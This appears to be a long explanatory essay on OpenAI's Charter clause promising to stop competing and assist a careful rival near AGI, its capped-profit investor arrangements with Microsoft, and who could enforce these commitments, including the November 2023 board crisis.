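| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Most of OpenAI's technical progress at once | Copies are easy to steal and impossible to take back |
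| Merger | Everything above, under one management | Owners on both sides and regulators would have to agree |

Help with safety fits the clause's stated purpose best, because giving the other project computing power or model weights could make AGI arrive sooner. OpenAI also might not have been free to give away its computing power. In December 2018 Altman was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft, so OpenAI was renting from Google, its main rival.

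OpenAI's 2019 offer to merge with a value-aligned organization is the largest form of help. OpenAI described it as part of the Charter, but the Charter contains no such offer. The 2019 sentence is a weaker promise than the Charter's because it replaces "commit" with "willing" and gives no trigger. It also drops the requirement that the other organization be safety-conscious. A merger would also need other parties' agreement. Microsoft obtained a veto over any merger under the clause as part of its 2019 investment, according to Tech Brew, and Anthropic turned down a merger that OpenAI's board proposed in November 2023.

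### The missing agreements

OpenAI left all of this to agreements it would negotiate one project at a time. Each agreement would have to cover who owns the resulting technology, who pays OpenAI's staff, what OpenAI may inspect and what happens if the leading project becomes less careful. Felstead asks whether OpenAI has already made any such agreement and at what point it would start. Timing matters because the example trigger allows about two years, and negotiations between two large companies could take much of that. OpenAI set no deadline for the talks and didn't say whether it would stop competing while they went on.

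OpenAI also didn't say when it could resume work after stopping. A project with only slightly better than even odds of succeeding within two years will miss that deadline almost half the time. By then OpenAI might have lost its researchers and fallen two years behind, and the world would have one fewer careful developer. But if OpenAI could resume whenever the leading project ran late, that project would still have a reason to hurry. A workable agreement might have OpenAI stop for a fixed period and let an outside panel extend it.

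### Hard cases

Suppose two careful rivals each have a 35% chance of building AGI within two years, and their chances are independent. Neither passes the better-than-even line, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 58%. OpenAI could then be in the kind of late-stage race it feared, with no duty to stop. If both rivals did pass the line, OpenAI would have to choose between them, because it promised to assist "this project", in the singular. The choice affects safety in the Armstrong model. If enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.1, the leader's safety level can be at most 0.2. Help that adds 0.1 to the leader's capability raises that limit to 0.4. The same help given to the runner-up removes the lead and lowers the limit to zero, while equal help to both leaves it at 0.2. OpenAI might do more good by offering help only if the two agreed to work together.

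The clause's wording is ambiguous when two projects are nearly tied. Suppose a rival's chance of building AGI within two years passes 50% in March, and OpenAI's does in May. If "before we do" goes with "comes close", OpenAI has to stop because the rival came close first. If it goes with "building AGI", OpenAI has to stop only if the rival is likely to finish first, and by May OpenAI may expect to finish first itself. OpenAI would have a strong incentive to prefer the second reading. Stopping would also be hardest at this point, because OpenAI would be giving up an even chance of winning.

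The leading rival might refuse OpenAI's help because it fears spies or doesn't want a competitor's staff in its offices. OpenAI could still stop without anyone's permission, which would give the rival more time, and publish its safety research for the rival to use. A refusal therefore seems a poor excuse for continuing to race. But OpenAI didn't rule it out, and could argue that a promise to stop and assist no longer applies when assistance is impossible.

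The clause commits OpenAI to nothing if OpenAI is in the lead. It doesn't have to slow down, accept a rival's help or share what it has learned, even though a leader under pressure is just as tempted to cut corners as a lab that is behind. If every lab adopted the same clause, all the duties would fall on those behind. That might still make the race safer, but a lab that expects to lead gives up little by making such a promise.

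The most difficult case is a reckless third developer that ignores everyone else's restraint. Read literally, the clause only stops OpenAI from competing with the careful project, so OpenAI might claim that it was still building AGI to beat the reckless one. In practice, racing the reckless developer would also mean racing the careful project. OpenAI would do better to put its resources into the careful project, and helping with capabilities is easier to justify in this case. In the Armstrong model with the same enmity, a leader that is 0.15 ahead of the reckless lab can have a safety level of at most 0.3. If OpenAI's help raises the lead to 0.25, the limit rises to 0.5. The leader becomes safer only if it uses the larger lead for precautions, so OpenAI would want the agreement to require that.

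### Can OpenAI lead and also step aside?

Directly after the clause, the Charter states that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". The two passages are consistent in principle, because OpenAI can compete until a qualifying rival is close and then stop. The clause arguably even requires technical leadership, because a lab far behind the frontier would struggle to judge how close a rival was, would have little help to offer, and would not ease the pressure on other labs by leaving the race.

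Until the clause is triggered, OpenAI's position near the front adds to the pressure on other labs to hurry. OpenAI promises to remove that pressure only near the end of the race, when the leading lab may already have built its system around shortcuts. Stopping also becomes harder each year because OpenAI has to hire people who want to win, buy computers and attract investors.

OpenAI seeks technical leadership because it thinks advocacy alone isn't enough, and this creates another problem. A lab that stops competing soon falls behind, so by OpenAI's own reasoning it would also lose much of its influence, unless its agreement with the leading project gave it some. Executives could sincerely conclude that the mission required them to keep competing. The passages are consistent if OpenAI leads first and later stops to assist another project, but the need to lead is also its most respectable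 argument for never stopping.

### Should OpenAI have been more precise?

In 2018 nobody could say who the rival would be or what a system close to AGI would look like. OpenAI's best-known project that spring was a team of bots that played the video game Dota 2. Zilis told Musk on 23 April that a sharp rise in their performance had people inside OpenAI worried that AGI might come sooner than they had thought. A trigger based on signs like these would have become outdated. A fixed test would also have given labs a reason to cheat, because a lab that passed it would gain OpenAI's help and lose a strong competitor. And OpenAI might have had to assist a project that met every written criterion but that its own safety researchers considered dangerous.

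Felstead criticizes the clause for its lack of criteria. He argues that anyone worried about OpenAI moving the goalposts should first notice that "no goalposts exist". This flexibility helps OpenAI most when a rival is about to build AGI, which is when the clause is supposed to apply. OpenAI will then have more to lose from a strict reading than ever before, and honest people can persuade themselves that a vague condition hasn't quite been met. Vagueness also weakens the promise long before then, because a rival that can't tell when OpenAI would stop has no reason to slow down in the expectation that it will.

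The defense works for the criteria, but OpenAI could have set out a procedure without knowing what AGI would look like. It could have said who would review rivals' progress, how often, and whether they would publish their estimates. It could also have promised to consult outside experts once any project seemed to have, say, a one-in-four chance of building AGI, and left the final decision open. The attorneys general of California and Delaware now meet quarterly with OpenAI staff, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer. They could ask how close OpenAI thinks its competitors are to AGI, but they would have no published standard for judging the answer.

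### The antitrust problem

Competition law makes the promise harder to keep. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts normally treat an agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal, whatever its purpose. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. If a court treated an agreement to stop as a restriction on output, OpenAI couldn't defend it by showing that it made a disaster less likely.

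Felstead argues that if OpenAI only stopped competing, there would be less competition but not the agreement that antitrust law requires. Assisting a rival would involve an agreement, because the rival presumably has to consent and OpenAI plans to negotiate the terms. A court might then see two competitors agreeing that one of them will stop making a product. Felstead concludes only that the clause could raise antitrust issues, since a real case would depend on the details.

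OpenAI could argue against the stricter approach, which courts sometimes drop when they have little experience of an arrangement or when an industry can't offer its product without cooperation. Sports leagues are the standard example of such an industry, because teams have to agree on rules before they can play. Felstead discusses a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which AI developers pause when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Felstead thinks a direct agreement to pause carries considerable legal risk, but that an independent auditor using objective tests could help the developers argue for the rule of reason. If that is right, a clearer trigger would make the stop-and-assist clause easier to defend in court as well as easier to trust. A pause required by law would not violate antitrust law.

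A merger would fall under a different law, the Clayton Act, which prohibits mergers that harm competition. The clause applies when the other project is close to AGI and OpenAI is probably among the few serious alternatives, which would make a merger harder to defend. A long review could also use up much of the two years.

One friendly official couldn't remove the antitrust risk either, because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce the federal rules, and state attorneys general and private companies can sue too. Until 2024 the two federal agencies had joint guidelines acknowledging that competitors sometimes need to collaborate. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted the United States to be an AI giant but also wanted to make sure companies didn't break the rules on "information-sharing and collaboration".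 He added that his team discussed the subject every day (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

In September 2026, Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competing labs could discuss safety. He said that governments only had to permit the talks, not join them. The waiver would remove one obstacle to preparing for the clause, since OpenAI and a rival could compare forecasts and safety plans. But a waiver for conversations wouldn't obviously cover an agreement in which one lab stops developing its models and gives the other its computers.

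The European Union has no equivalent waiver. Constantin notes that it abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and that since then it has created informal protection for standards agreed between competitors only where they concern sustainability. In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield examined how EU competition law applies to several proposals for cooperation between AI companies, including this kind of assistance, and found significant potential conflicts.

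OpenAI could avoid most of these problems by stopping on its own and publishing its safety research. This would give the leading project more time without negotiation, but OpenAI would have no right to inspect that project's work or insist that it use the time for safety.

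## How did the profit cap work?

An investor who put $10 million into OpenAI LP during the first round, when the cap was 100 times the investment, could receive up to $1 billion in total. TechCrunch used this example on the day of the announcement. If the investor's share of the profits eventually came to $3 billion, the other $2 billion would be residual value and go to the nonprofit.

Investors in OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary got a right to part of its profits rather than ordinary shares, as Sherwood News explains. They would be paid only if OpenAI made a profit and chose to distribute it. Directors without a financial stake decided on payouts, and GeekWire found in court filings that Microsoft could also block a payout.

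OpenAI didn't expect to pay returns to investors or employees soon. In its 2019 announcement, it said it hoped to work out how to earn a return "only once we've created safe AGI". It also expected success to create value "orders of magnitude" greater than what it would owe them. The cap suited a company that might earn more than any other in history after years of earning almost nothing.

### There was never a single cap

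The 100x cap often attributed to OpenAI applied only to the first round, whose investors included Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation and the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures. OpenAI negotiated a cap with each partner in advance. It justified the first multiple by the risks those investors were taking, and expected to offer lower multiples as it made progress. In 2021 Altman said the cap was "single digits now", apparently meaning the cap for new investors. Lower caps for later investors didn't reduce what OpenAI might owe the first ones.

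The news site Semafor reported in January 2023 that the cap still varied between groups of investors. According to Analytics Drift's summary of that report, this was unusual for a venture deal, which investors hope might return 20 or 30 times their money. Venture funds depend on a few enormous successes to pay for many failures, so a single-digit cap removes much of the return they are looking for.

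Most of the money in OpenAI LP probably never had a 100x cap. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). Under the 2023 terms, it could receive up to $92 billion on all three investments. A 100x cap on the first billion alone would have allowed $100 billion, so Microsoft must have had a lower cap. According to GeekWire, that first billion made up 85% of the partners' capital at the time, so the other partners had put in less than $180 million. Even at 100x, they could have received only about $18 billion between them.

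Microsoft's $92 billion cap was about seven times its $13 billion investment, which fits Altman's remark about single digits. But it was far more money than 100 times $180 million, which is $18 billion. As OpenAI raised more, the multiples fell, but the total it might have to pay investors before the nonprofit received any residual value rose.

### Who would be paid first?

Semafor was the first to report how OpenAI and Microsoft planned to divide the profits. Fortune (2023) relayed that Microsoft would take 75% until it had recovered its investment. After that, Microsoft would get 49%, other investors 49% and the nonprofit 2%. Two weeks later, *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) added the profit limits from documents that Fortune had seen. The table combines the two reports.

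| Stage | Who receives the profits | When the stage ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI's first investors | They have recovered their original capital |
| 2 | Microsoft takes 75% | Microsoft has recovered its $13 billion |
| 3 | Microsoft takes 49%, other investors and employees 49%, the nonprofit 2% | Microsoft reaches $92 billion and the others about $150 billion |
| 4 | The nonprofit takes the investors' and employees' shares | Never |

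Kahn summed up the arrangement as "OpenAI is lending the company to Microsoft", for a period that depended on how quickly OpenAI could make money and could have been long. Leaving aside the first investors' capital, Microsoft would have recovered its $13 billion once OpenAI had distributed about $17 billion. If the $92 billion included that recovered money, Microsoft would then have needed another $79 billion, which at 49% of profits would have required a further $161 billion in distributions. OpenAI would have paid out nearly $180 billion by the time Microsoft reached its limit, including about $3 billion to the nonprofit for its 2% share.

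The trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 largely confirmed these terms. Musk's lawyers produced a memo to Microsoft's board from January 2023 that gave $92 billion as the "target redemption amount", the agreement's term for the most an investor could receive. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, also reported testimony from David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert witness for Musk, that OpenAI would have had to make $275 billion to pay every investor's target amount in full. This is more than the $242 billion in Kahn's account, partly because Schizer included $6.08 billion for the nonprofit.

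The nonprofit had a target amount because it counted as an investor. The agreement valued the intellectual property it had contributed at $60.8 million, and its target of $6.08 billion was exactly 100 times that, the same multiple as for the first round. The target was also about 2% of the $275 billion, which matches Semafor's report. Schizer objected to this split and asked whether Microsoft's contribution had really been 15 times more important than the nonprofit's. When asked about the $92 billion, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pointed out that Microsoft could have ended up with nothing.

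Schizer's comparison is fair for a moderately successful OpenAI but misleading for an enormously successful one, because it leaves out the residual value. If OpenAI had distributed $275 billion, the nonprofit would have received 2% of it. Under the same terms, it would have received about 46% of $500 billion and about 91% of $3 trillion. Local News Matters reported that OpenAI called three experts to rebut Schizer's testimony. The case then ended on the question of whether Musk had sued in time, so the court didn't decide whether the split was fair.

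### What the cap left out

The cap applied to returns on investment, and Microsoft had other ways to make money from OpenAI. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), Nadella testified that payments for Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, were a separate source of income. Microsoft also had a license to build OpenAI's technology into its own products. By the time of the trial, a Microsoft executive put the company's total revenue from the relationship at roughly $9.5 billion, according to Quartz. That figure is before costs, and Microsoft had spent heavily on computers to earn it. Microsoft could collect this revenue even while OpenAI was losing money and its investors were receiving no profits.

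In an email of 14 July 2019, which GeekWire found among the court filings, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She thought that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from Azure than from any capped return.

However, Microsoft stood to lose its rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, perhaps long before it had collected $92 billion. Hays (2024), in *OpenAI’s $100 billion mega deal doesn’t make a lot of sense*, thought that other investors might also have received nothing from AGI. The definition of AGI could have mattered more to them than the cap's multiple.

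### What employees had

OpenAI paid its staff partly in "profit participation units", which were also rights to future profits. These had caps too, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the multiple. In 2023 some outside observers understood it to be ten times a unit's original value. Kahn's documents group employees with the venture investors, with a combined limit of about $150 billion.

Employees could make money from their units before OpenAI made a profit. Victor and Woo reported in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* that OpenAI arranged a sale in 2023 in which investors bought units from staff. Suppose an employee received a unit worth $10 with a cap of $100, and later sold it for $60. The employee has received six times the unit's original value, but the money came from the buyer, so OpenAI has distributed nothing. If the cap stays with the unit, the buyer can make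 a profit of at most $40.

One complaint about this arrangement was that employees whose units had nearly reached the cap had good reason to sell and no financial reason to care about the company's long-term value. Ordinary shares would have given them a reason to stay and build something lasting, but also a reason to want unlimited profits, which OpenAI said it was trying to avoid.

### A cap that grew by 20% a year

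In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported a rule change under which the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a 100x cap would double in under four years. The table shows how the caps would grow if OpenAI paid out nothing in the meantime and the increase applied to every investor's claim.

| Annual increases | A 100x cap | Microsoft's limit | All investors' limits |
|---|---|---|---|
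| None | 100x | $92 billion | $275 billion |
| 5 | 249x | $229 billion | $684 billion |
| 10 | 619x | $570 billion | $1.7 trillion |
| 20 | 3,834x | $3.5 trillion | $10.5 trillion |

OpenAI appears never to have announced or explained the change. The best evidence for it is a footnote in Microsoft's January 2023 board memo, which gave the 20% annual increase. Nadella confirmed the memo's figures in court, according to GeekWire. Luciano-Adams reported that Microsoft's limit would also rise with inflation. If inflation added three percentage points a year, a 100x cap would reach about 793x after ten years instead of 619x.

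When OpenAI defended the cap in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a month after Microsoft's memo, it didn't mention that the caps would grow. Each investor's return would still have had a limit on any given day, but that limit would have kept rising until OpenAI paid it in full, so nobody could have known in advance the most an investor might receive.

There was a reasonable case for some annual increase in the cap, to compensate investors for waiting. A fixed multiple is worth less the longer an investor has to wait for it. Seven times an investment is a return of about 22% a year if the money arrives after ten years, but only about 10% a year if it arrives after twenty. With a fixed cap, investors would want OpenAI to make profits quickly, which is an awkward incentive for a company that says it might need to slow down.

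But 20% is a lot to pay, especially on top of inflation. On total claims of $275 billion, the first increase would have been $55 billion. OpenAI would have had to distribute at least that much in a year just to stop the total from growing, and GeekWire put OpenAI's entire 2025 revenue at a little over $20 billion. Unless OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in the world within a few years, the nonprofit's residual value would have become more remote every year. Schizer similarly testified at the trial that the increases for investors would come at the expense of the nonprofit's residual.

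The increases would have mattered less if AGI had produced wealth on the scale OpenAI imagined. Even after 20 years, total claims of $10.5 trillion would have left something for the nonprofit if the company's profits had reached many tens of trillions. The rising cap could therefore still have limited investors' gains in the most extreme case, but not in intermediate cases where OpenAI became only as profitable as today's largest technology companies.

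The day after the 2019 announcement, Irpan's blog post *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* reported that critics were already asking how anyone could know the 100x cap wouldn't later become 1000x. With annual increases of 20%, the cap would have passed 1000x after 13 years.

### Could the cap ever have limited anyone?

Critics have made two opposite complaints about the 100x cap. The first, which many made in 2019, was that it was too high to matter. TechCrunch reported concern that the structure was "limited" in name only, and suggested that a cap of 10x or 20x might have met many of the same goals. Irpan compared 100x with the return from investing early in a really good startup, but not one of the most successful ever. On this view, the cap would affect investors only if OpenAI did even better than that.

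By 2025 OpenAI looked like one of those companies, and some people began to argue that the cap had been too low. If OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less when the first investors bought in, a valuation of $300 billion would be at least a hundredfold increase, and those investors would seem to have reached their cap. In October 2025 OpenAI was valued at $500 billion.

One problem with this argument is that OpenAI issued many new claims on its profits after 2019, which shrank the first investors' share of the company. If their share halved, a hundredfold rise in the company's value would have made their stake worth only 50 times what they paid.

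The larger problem is that the cap counted only profits OpenAI had actually distributed, not increases in its valuation, and OpenAI was losing money. Kahn's documents projected a loss of $544.5 million for 2022, before the cost of employees' stock options. Fortune (2024) reported an expected loss of $5 billion for 2024. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026), which draws on audited accounts, put the 2025 loss at about $38.5 billion. Because that loss is larger than the company's spending, it must include accounting charges as well as cash, but OpenAI clearly had no profits to share. An investor whose stake had risen sharply in value could still have made no progress toward the cap.

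A capped stake should also be worth less than its cap, because nobody should pay $1 billion today for the right to receive at most $1 billion at some uncertain future date. If buyers valued the first investors' stakes at close to 100 times their original price, they probably expected the cap to rise or disappear. Hays wrote in August 2024 that changes to the cap might already be coming to keep investors happy. Valuations after that date are therefore poor evidence of what the stakes were worth with the cap in place.

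Even so, the cap could matter long before OpenAI distributed any profits, because it reduced what investors would pay for a stake. When OpenAI removed the cap in its October 2025 restructuring, Microsoft received 27% of a company valued at $500 billion, a stake worth about $135 billion. Under the old terms, Microsoft could have received at most $92 billion, or about $110 billion after the cap's first annual increase, and it would have had to wait years for the money. The 2019 critics were right that a 100x cap allowed the first investors very large returns, but the lower caps on later, much larger investments had become a constraint before OpenAI made any profit.

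## Who could enforce the promises before 2025?

Before 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit board had the main power to enforce both promises. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could step in if the directors betrayed the charity's purpose. Rival developers and the public had no legal right to enforce either promise.

### The legal chain

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, a business in which a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners contribute money or work in return for a share of the profits. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners. By September 2025, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the nonprofit exercised its control through OpenAI GP LLC, a company it wholly owned. Microsoft owned a minority stake in a subsidiary of OpenAI LP, which held the majority,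 as the Columbia Law School blog post *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* explains.

Control wouldn't have meant much without the partnership's duty to put the Charter first. No law imposes such a duty on a for-profit company, and Not for Private Gain notes in a follow-up letter of May 2025 that OpenAI had to create it by contract. Under the operating agreement, the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit" (quoted in Frazier (2025), *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*). OpenAI put a warning about this in a big purple box at the start of the paperwork that investors and employees signed. It also advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

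Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership, and those who did sat out votes on conflicts between investors and the mission. In March 2019 the board had three employees (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and five outsiders, including Reid Hoffman, whose charitable foundation was among the first investors. OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement whether the foundation's investment counted as a stake of Hoffman's own. It also reserved the right to "update our implementation as the world changes".

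Altman described the structure to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, as evidence that OpenAI would stay focused on its mission. *Not for Private Gain* quotes the five safeguards in his written testimony:

1. The principal entity was the nonprofit, a public charity.
2. The for-profit business had profit caps, and the nonprofit fully controlled it.
3. Directors had to act in furtherance of the mission, and the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors".
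4. A majority of the board was independent, and independent directors held no equity.
5. "Binding legal commitments" capped the profits of investors and employees, and the nonprofit kept all the residual value.

Altman added that OpenAI had reserved AGI technologies for the nonprofit to govern. The stop-and-assist clause was not one of the five safeguards. Most of those safeguards depended on the directors being independent and willing to overrule the company's managers.

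### Who could act on a breach?

The board could dismiss the chief executive, refuse to pay investors, or order the company to stop developing a model. If the directors were at fault, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could act, because state attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. Delaware had authority because OpenAI had incorporated there, and California because the charity held its assets there. Frazier describes OpenAI's stated mission as effectively a contract with the two states.

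*Not for Private Gain* relies on a 1991 Delaware case, *Oberly v. Kirby*, in which the court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose and protect the charity's assets. A decision that clearly threatens the purpose may not be binding, even if the directors who approved it had no personal stake in it. This gave the attorneys general a strong basis for challenging a board that gave away the nonprofit's rights for too little.

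The attorneys general of Delaware and California would have found it much harder to make the board step aside for a rival. OpenAI's articles of incorporation, the founding document it filed with the state, contain the mission but not the stop-and-assist clause, which is in the Charter. An attorney general would have had to show that continuing to compete threatened the mission, and the board could have answered that winning was the best way to serve it. The Charter might have helped as evidence of what the mission meant, especially in California, where courts are more willing to look beyond the articles. Delaware courts do so only if the articles' wording is ambiguous. Frazier also doubts that state attorneys general have the resources or political will to hold large companies to account, although these two did intervene in OpenAI's restructuring in 2025.

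A rival developer was not a party to any of these agreements, so it couldn't sue OpenAI for refusing to help. The public couldn't sue either, even though Altman had called humanity the main beneficiary. In 2018 Altman said OpenAI had published the Charter "so the public would hold us accountable to that", but the public could do this only through criticism. Donors' legal position was less certain. Musk's three-week trial, covered in KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, was decided on the timing of his lawsuit, so it doesn't settle whether a donor who sued in time could have enforced either promise.

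### A contract and a policy

The cap was the easier of the two promises to enforce. Each investor had signed a contract that limited its returns, so the nonprofit could refuse a demand for more without having to decide whether AGI was near or which rival was careful. But a board willing to give investors more could agree with them to loosen the limit, as OpenAI and Microsoft did with the 20% annual increases.

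The clause was a policy that the board had to choose to apply, and the directors first had to decide that a project qualified. Investors had accepted that the Charter came first, so they would have had a weak case if the board had decided to help a rival and they had lost everything. The contracts therefore protected the board if it wanted to step aside, but did not require it to.

Microsoft's rights complicated enforcement. Besides its reported veto over mergers, Microsoft could participate in "major decisions" that affected its commercial use of OpenAI's technology, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). These would almost certainly have included a decision to stop releasing models.

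The contracts also covered only the stakes people already held. Investors who accepted that their stakes might become worthless didn't have to put in more money, and employees who accepted the same risk could still resign. In November 2023, the freedom to withhold money or resign mattered more than the voting rules.

### The dismissal of Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as a director. The decision came from Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

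Sutskever explained how Altman's removal came about in sworn testimony on 1 October 2025, part of which appears in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year but thought it impossible until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors then left in quick succession for other reasons. An earlier attempt had failed. Willison's *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding* quotes a news report that the scientist who left in 2021 to form Anthropic, evidently Amodei, had gone to the board with colleagues to try to push Altman out. The board had the same legal power in both cases, but its membership had changed. The departures also left only three independent directors out of six, short of the majority that Altman had described to the Senate six months before his removal.

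At the independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. At the 2026 trial, she testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports.

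Toner and McCauley testified that Altman had withheld information from the board, according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become the next IBM*. Toner said she had become "used to the board not being very informed about things" and had concluded that Altman had little interest in helping it oversee the company (Lopatto 2026). This would have been a serious problem for the clause too, because directors who depend on the chief executive for information can't easily judge how close a rival is to AGI, especially if the chief executive wants to keep competing. The board may also have had no staff of its own to ask. Nadella testified that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, according to *The Adult in the Room* by the blogger ppb1701.

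According to Fortune (2023), Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the board dismissed Altman over a lack of trust, not AI safety, and had wanted to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission". The directors were using the power that the 2019 structure gave them, for roughly the purpose OpenAI had intended, but they weren't making a decision about the race or applying the stop-and-assist clause.

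### The approach to Anthropic

That weekend the board discussed a merger with Anthropic. The Information published the first account within days, in *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*. Harrison Dupré relayed in *OpenAI Secretly Tried to Merge With Anthropic* that the board had offered to combine the two companies and make Amodei chief executive, and that Amodei seems to have declined quickly.

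Sutskever's testimony confirms that a merger under Anthropic's leadership was proposed, but he said he didn't know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted Toner. He first heard of the idea on a board call, probably on Saturday 18 November, and then joined a second call with Dario Amodei, his sister and co-founder Daniela Amodei, and at least one other person from Anthropic. After the transcript came out, Toner publicly disputed that the merger was her suggestion, according to Marketing AI Institute.

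Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal and "really did not want OpenAI to merge with Anthropic". He remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all, but couldn't say whether anyone had actively argued for it. Toner was more cautious in her own testimony, calling it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"*. The board's other options were getting worse. Murati, whom it had made interim chief executive, was no longer willing to do the job, and the whole executive team was threatening to resign, according to Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, a summary of an AOL report on the testimony.

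There is no sign that anyone invoked the clause. Sutskever didn't mention it when lawyers asked about the merger, and Toner presented the idea as a way out of a leadership crisis. Neither suggested that Anthropic was close to AGI. By most measures OpenAI was ahead. The Decoder's *OpenAI board spoke with Anthropic about possible merger* put OpenAI's value at $80–90 billion, while Anthropic had recently sought a valuation of $20–30 billion and had less successful products. Under the clause, a developer that had fallen behind would help the leader, but in this case the leader was considering putting a smaller rival's chief executive in charge. The proposal was closer to OpenAI's 2019 merger offer, though nobody seems to have cited that either.

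Toner came closest to the thinking behind the clause in a meeting with OpenAI's executives. They told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that it would be consistent. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would serve the mission, but that his answer at the time was "definitely 'No'". The Charter supports Toner in principle, since it allows the mission to succeed through others. But letting a company collapse is different from handing its work to a careful rival, and by then the merger was the only plan for such a handover.

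The talks ended "extremely briefly" after they began. Anthropic had been excited about the idea but raised "practical obstacles", and Sutskever didn't know what they were. Marketing AI Institute reasonably guesses that they involved the two companies' agreements with investors. Google and Amazon had stakes of up to $6 billion in Anthropic, so a merger would have tied Microsoft's most important AI partner to two of its main competitors in cloud computing. If Microsoft had a veto over mergers, it had good reason to use it, although Anthropic seems to have dropped out before Microsoft needed to.

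### Why Altman came back

Altman returned five days after his dismissal. Hundreds of employees had threatened to quit, and The Decoder reported that more than 100 of OpenAI's customers contacted Anthropic over the weekend.

Employees had money at stake. The 2023 sale of their profit participation units was still pending, and the price depended on a valuation that might fall after Altman's departure. Their agreement to put the mission first gave them no reason to stay while their stakes lost value. Money probably wasn't their only motive, since the board's explanations hadn't satisfied them and many were loyal to Altman. Sutskever, who also had equity, testified that he hadn't been worried about losing it.

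Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but according to Semafor, it blocked Altman's dismissal by threatening to hire him and any employees who wanted to come. Nadella later testified that Microsoft's agreement gave it rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, not control of the company, according to RCPmag's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026). Those rights made the threat more credible. With a license to the technology, its own data centers and most of the staff, Microsoft could have rebuilt much of OpenAI, leaving the nonprofit in control of only what remained. Microsoft couldn't prevent the dismissal, but it could make it too damaging to uphold, so The Nation's *The Antitrust Lessons of the OpenAI Saga* slightly overstates its power in arguing that Microsoft didn't need to own OpenAI to control it.

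At the trial, Musk's lawyer questioned Altman about the terms of his return. California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* describes these as the removal of the original board and a new one vetted with Nadella's approval. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Luciano-Adams reported that Nadella acknowledged vetoing some proposed directors and approving others. He had suggested "mostly general business leaders" because, he said, "I didn't think the challenge was safety." Bret Taylor, the nonprofit's chairman, pointed out that the outgoing board had technically appointed the new one, so every formal rule of the 2019 structure survived the crisis. Microsoft also took a non-voting observer's seat on the board, but had given it up by July 2024 amid antitrust scrutiny (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024).

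### Weak control or a bad dismissal?

Toner and McCauley, former OpenAI board members, argued in the Economist in May 2024 that a company like OpenAI can't be trusted to govern itself. According to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024), they said OpenAI's "experiment in self-governance" was not enough to protect the public without regulation. On this reading, the nonprofit could control the company only as long as staff and investors liked its decisions.

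Others blamed the directors. Vinod Khosla, OpenAI's first venture investor, wrote that the wrong boards can damage companies and attacked the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Nadella called the crisis "amateur city". Both men had money at stake, but some of Sutskever's testimony supports them. He called the process "rushed" and the directors "inexperienced". He hadn't spoken to several of the people named in his memo, and he had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way". The board also didn't make sure its interim chief executive would stay. Better-prepared directors might have kept enough of the staff to survive.

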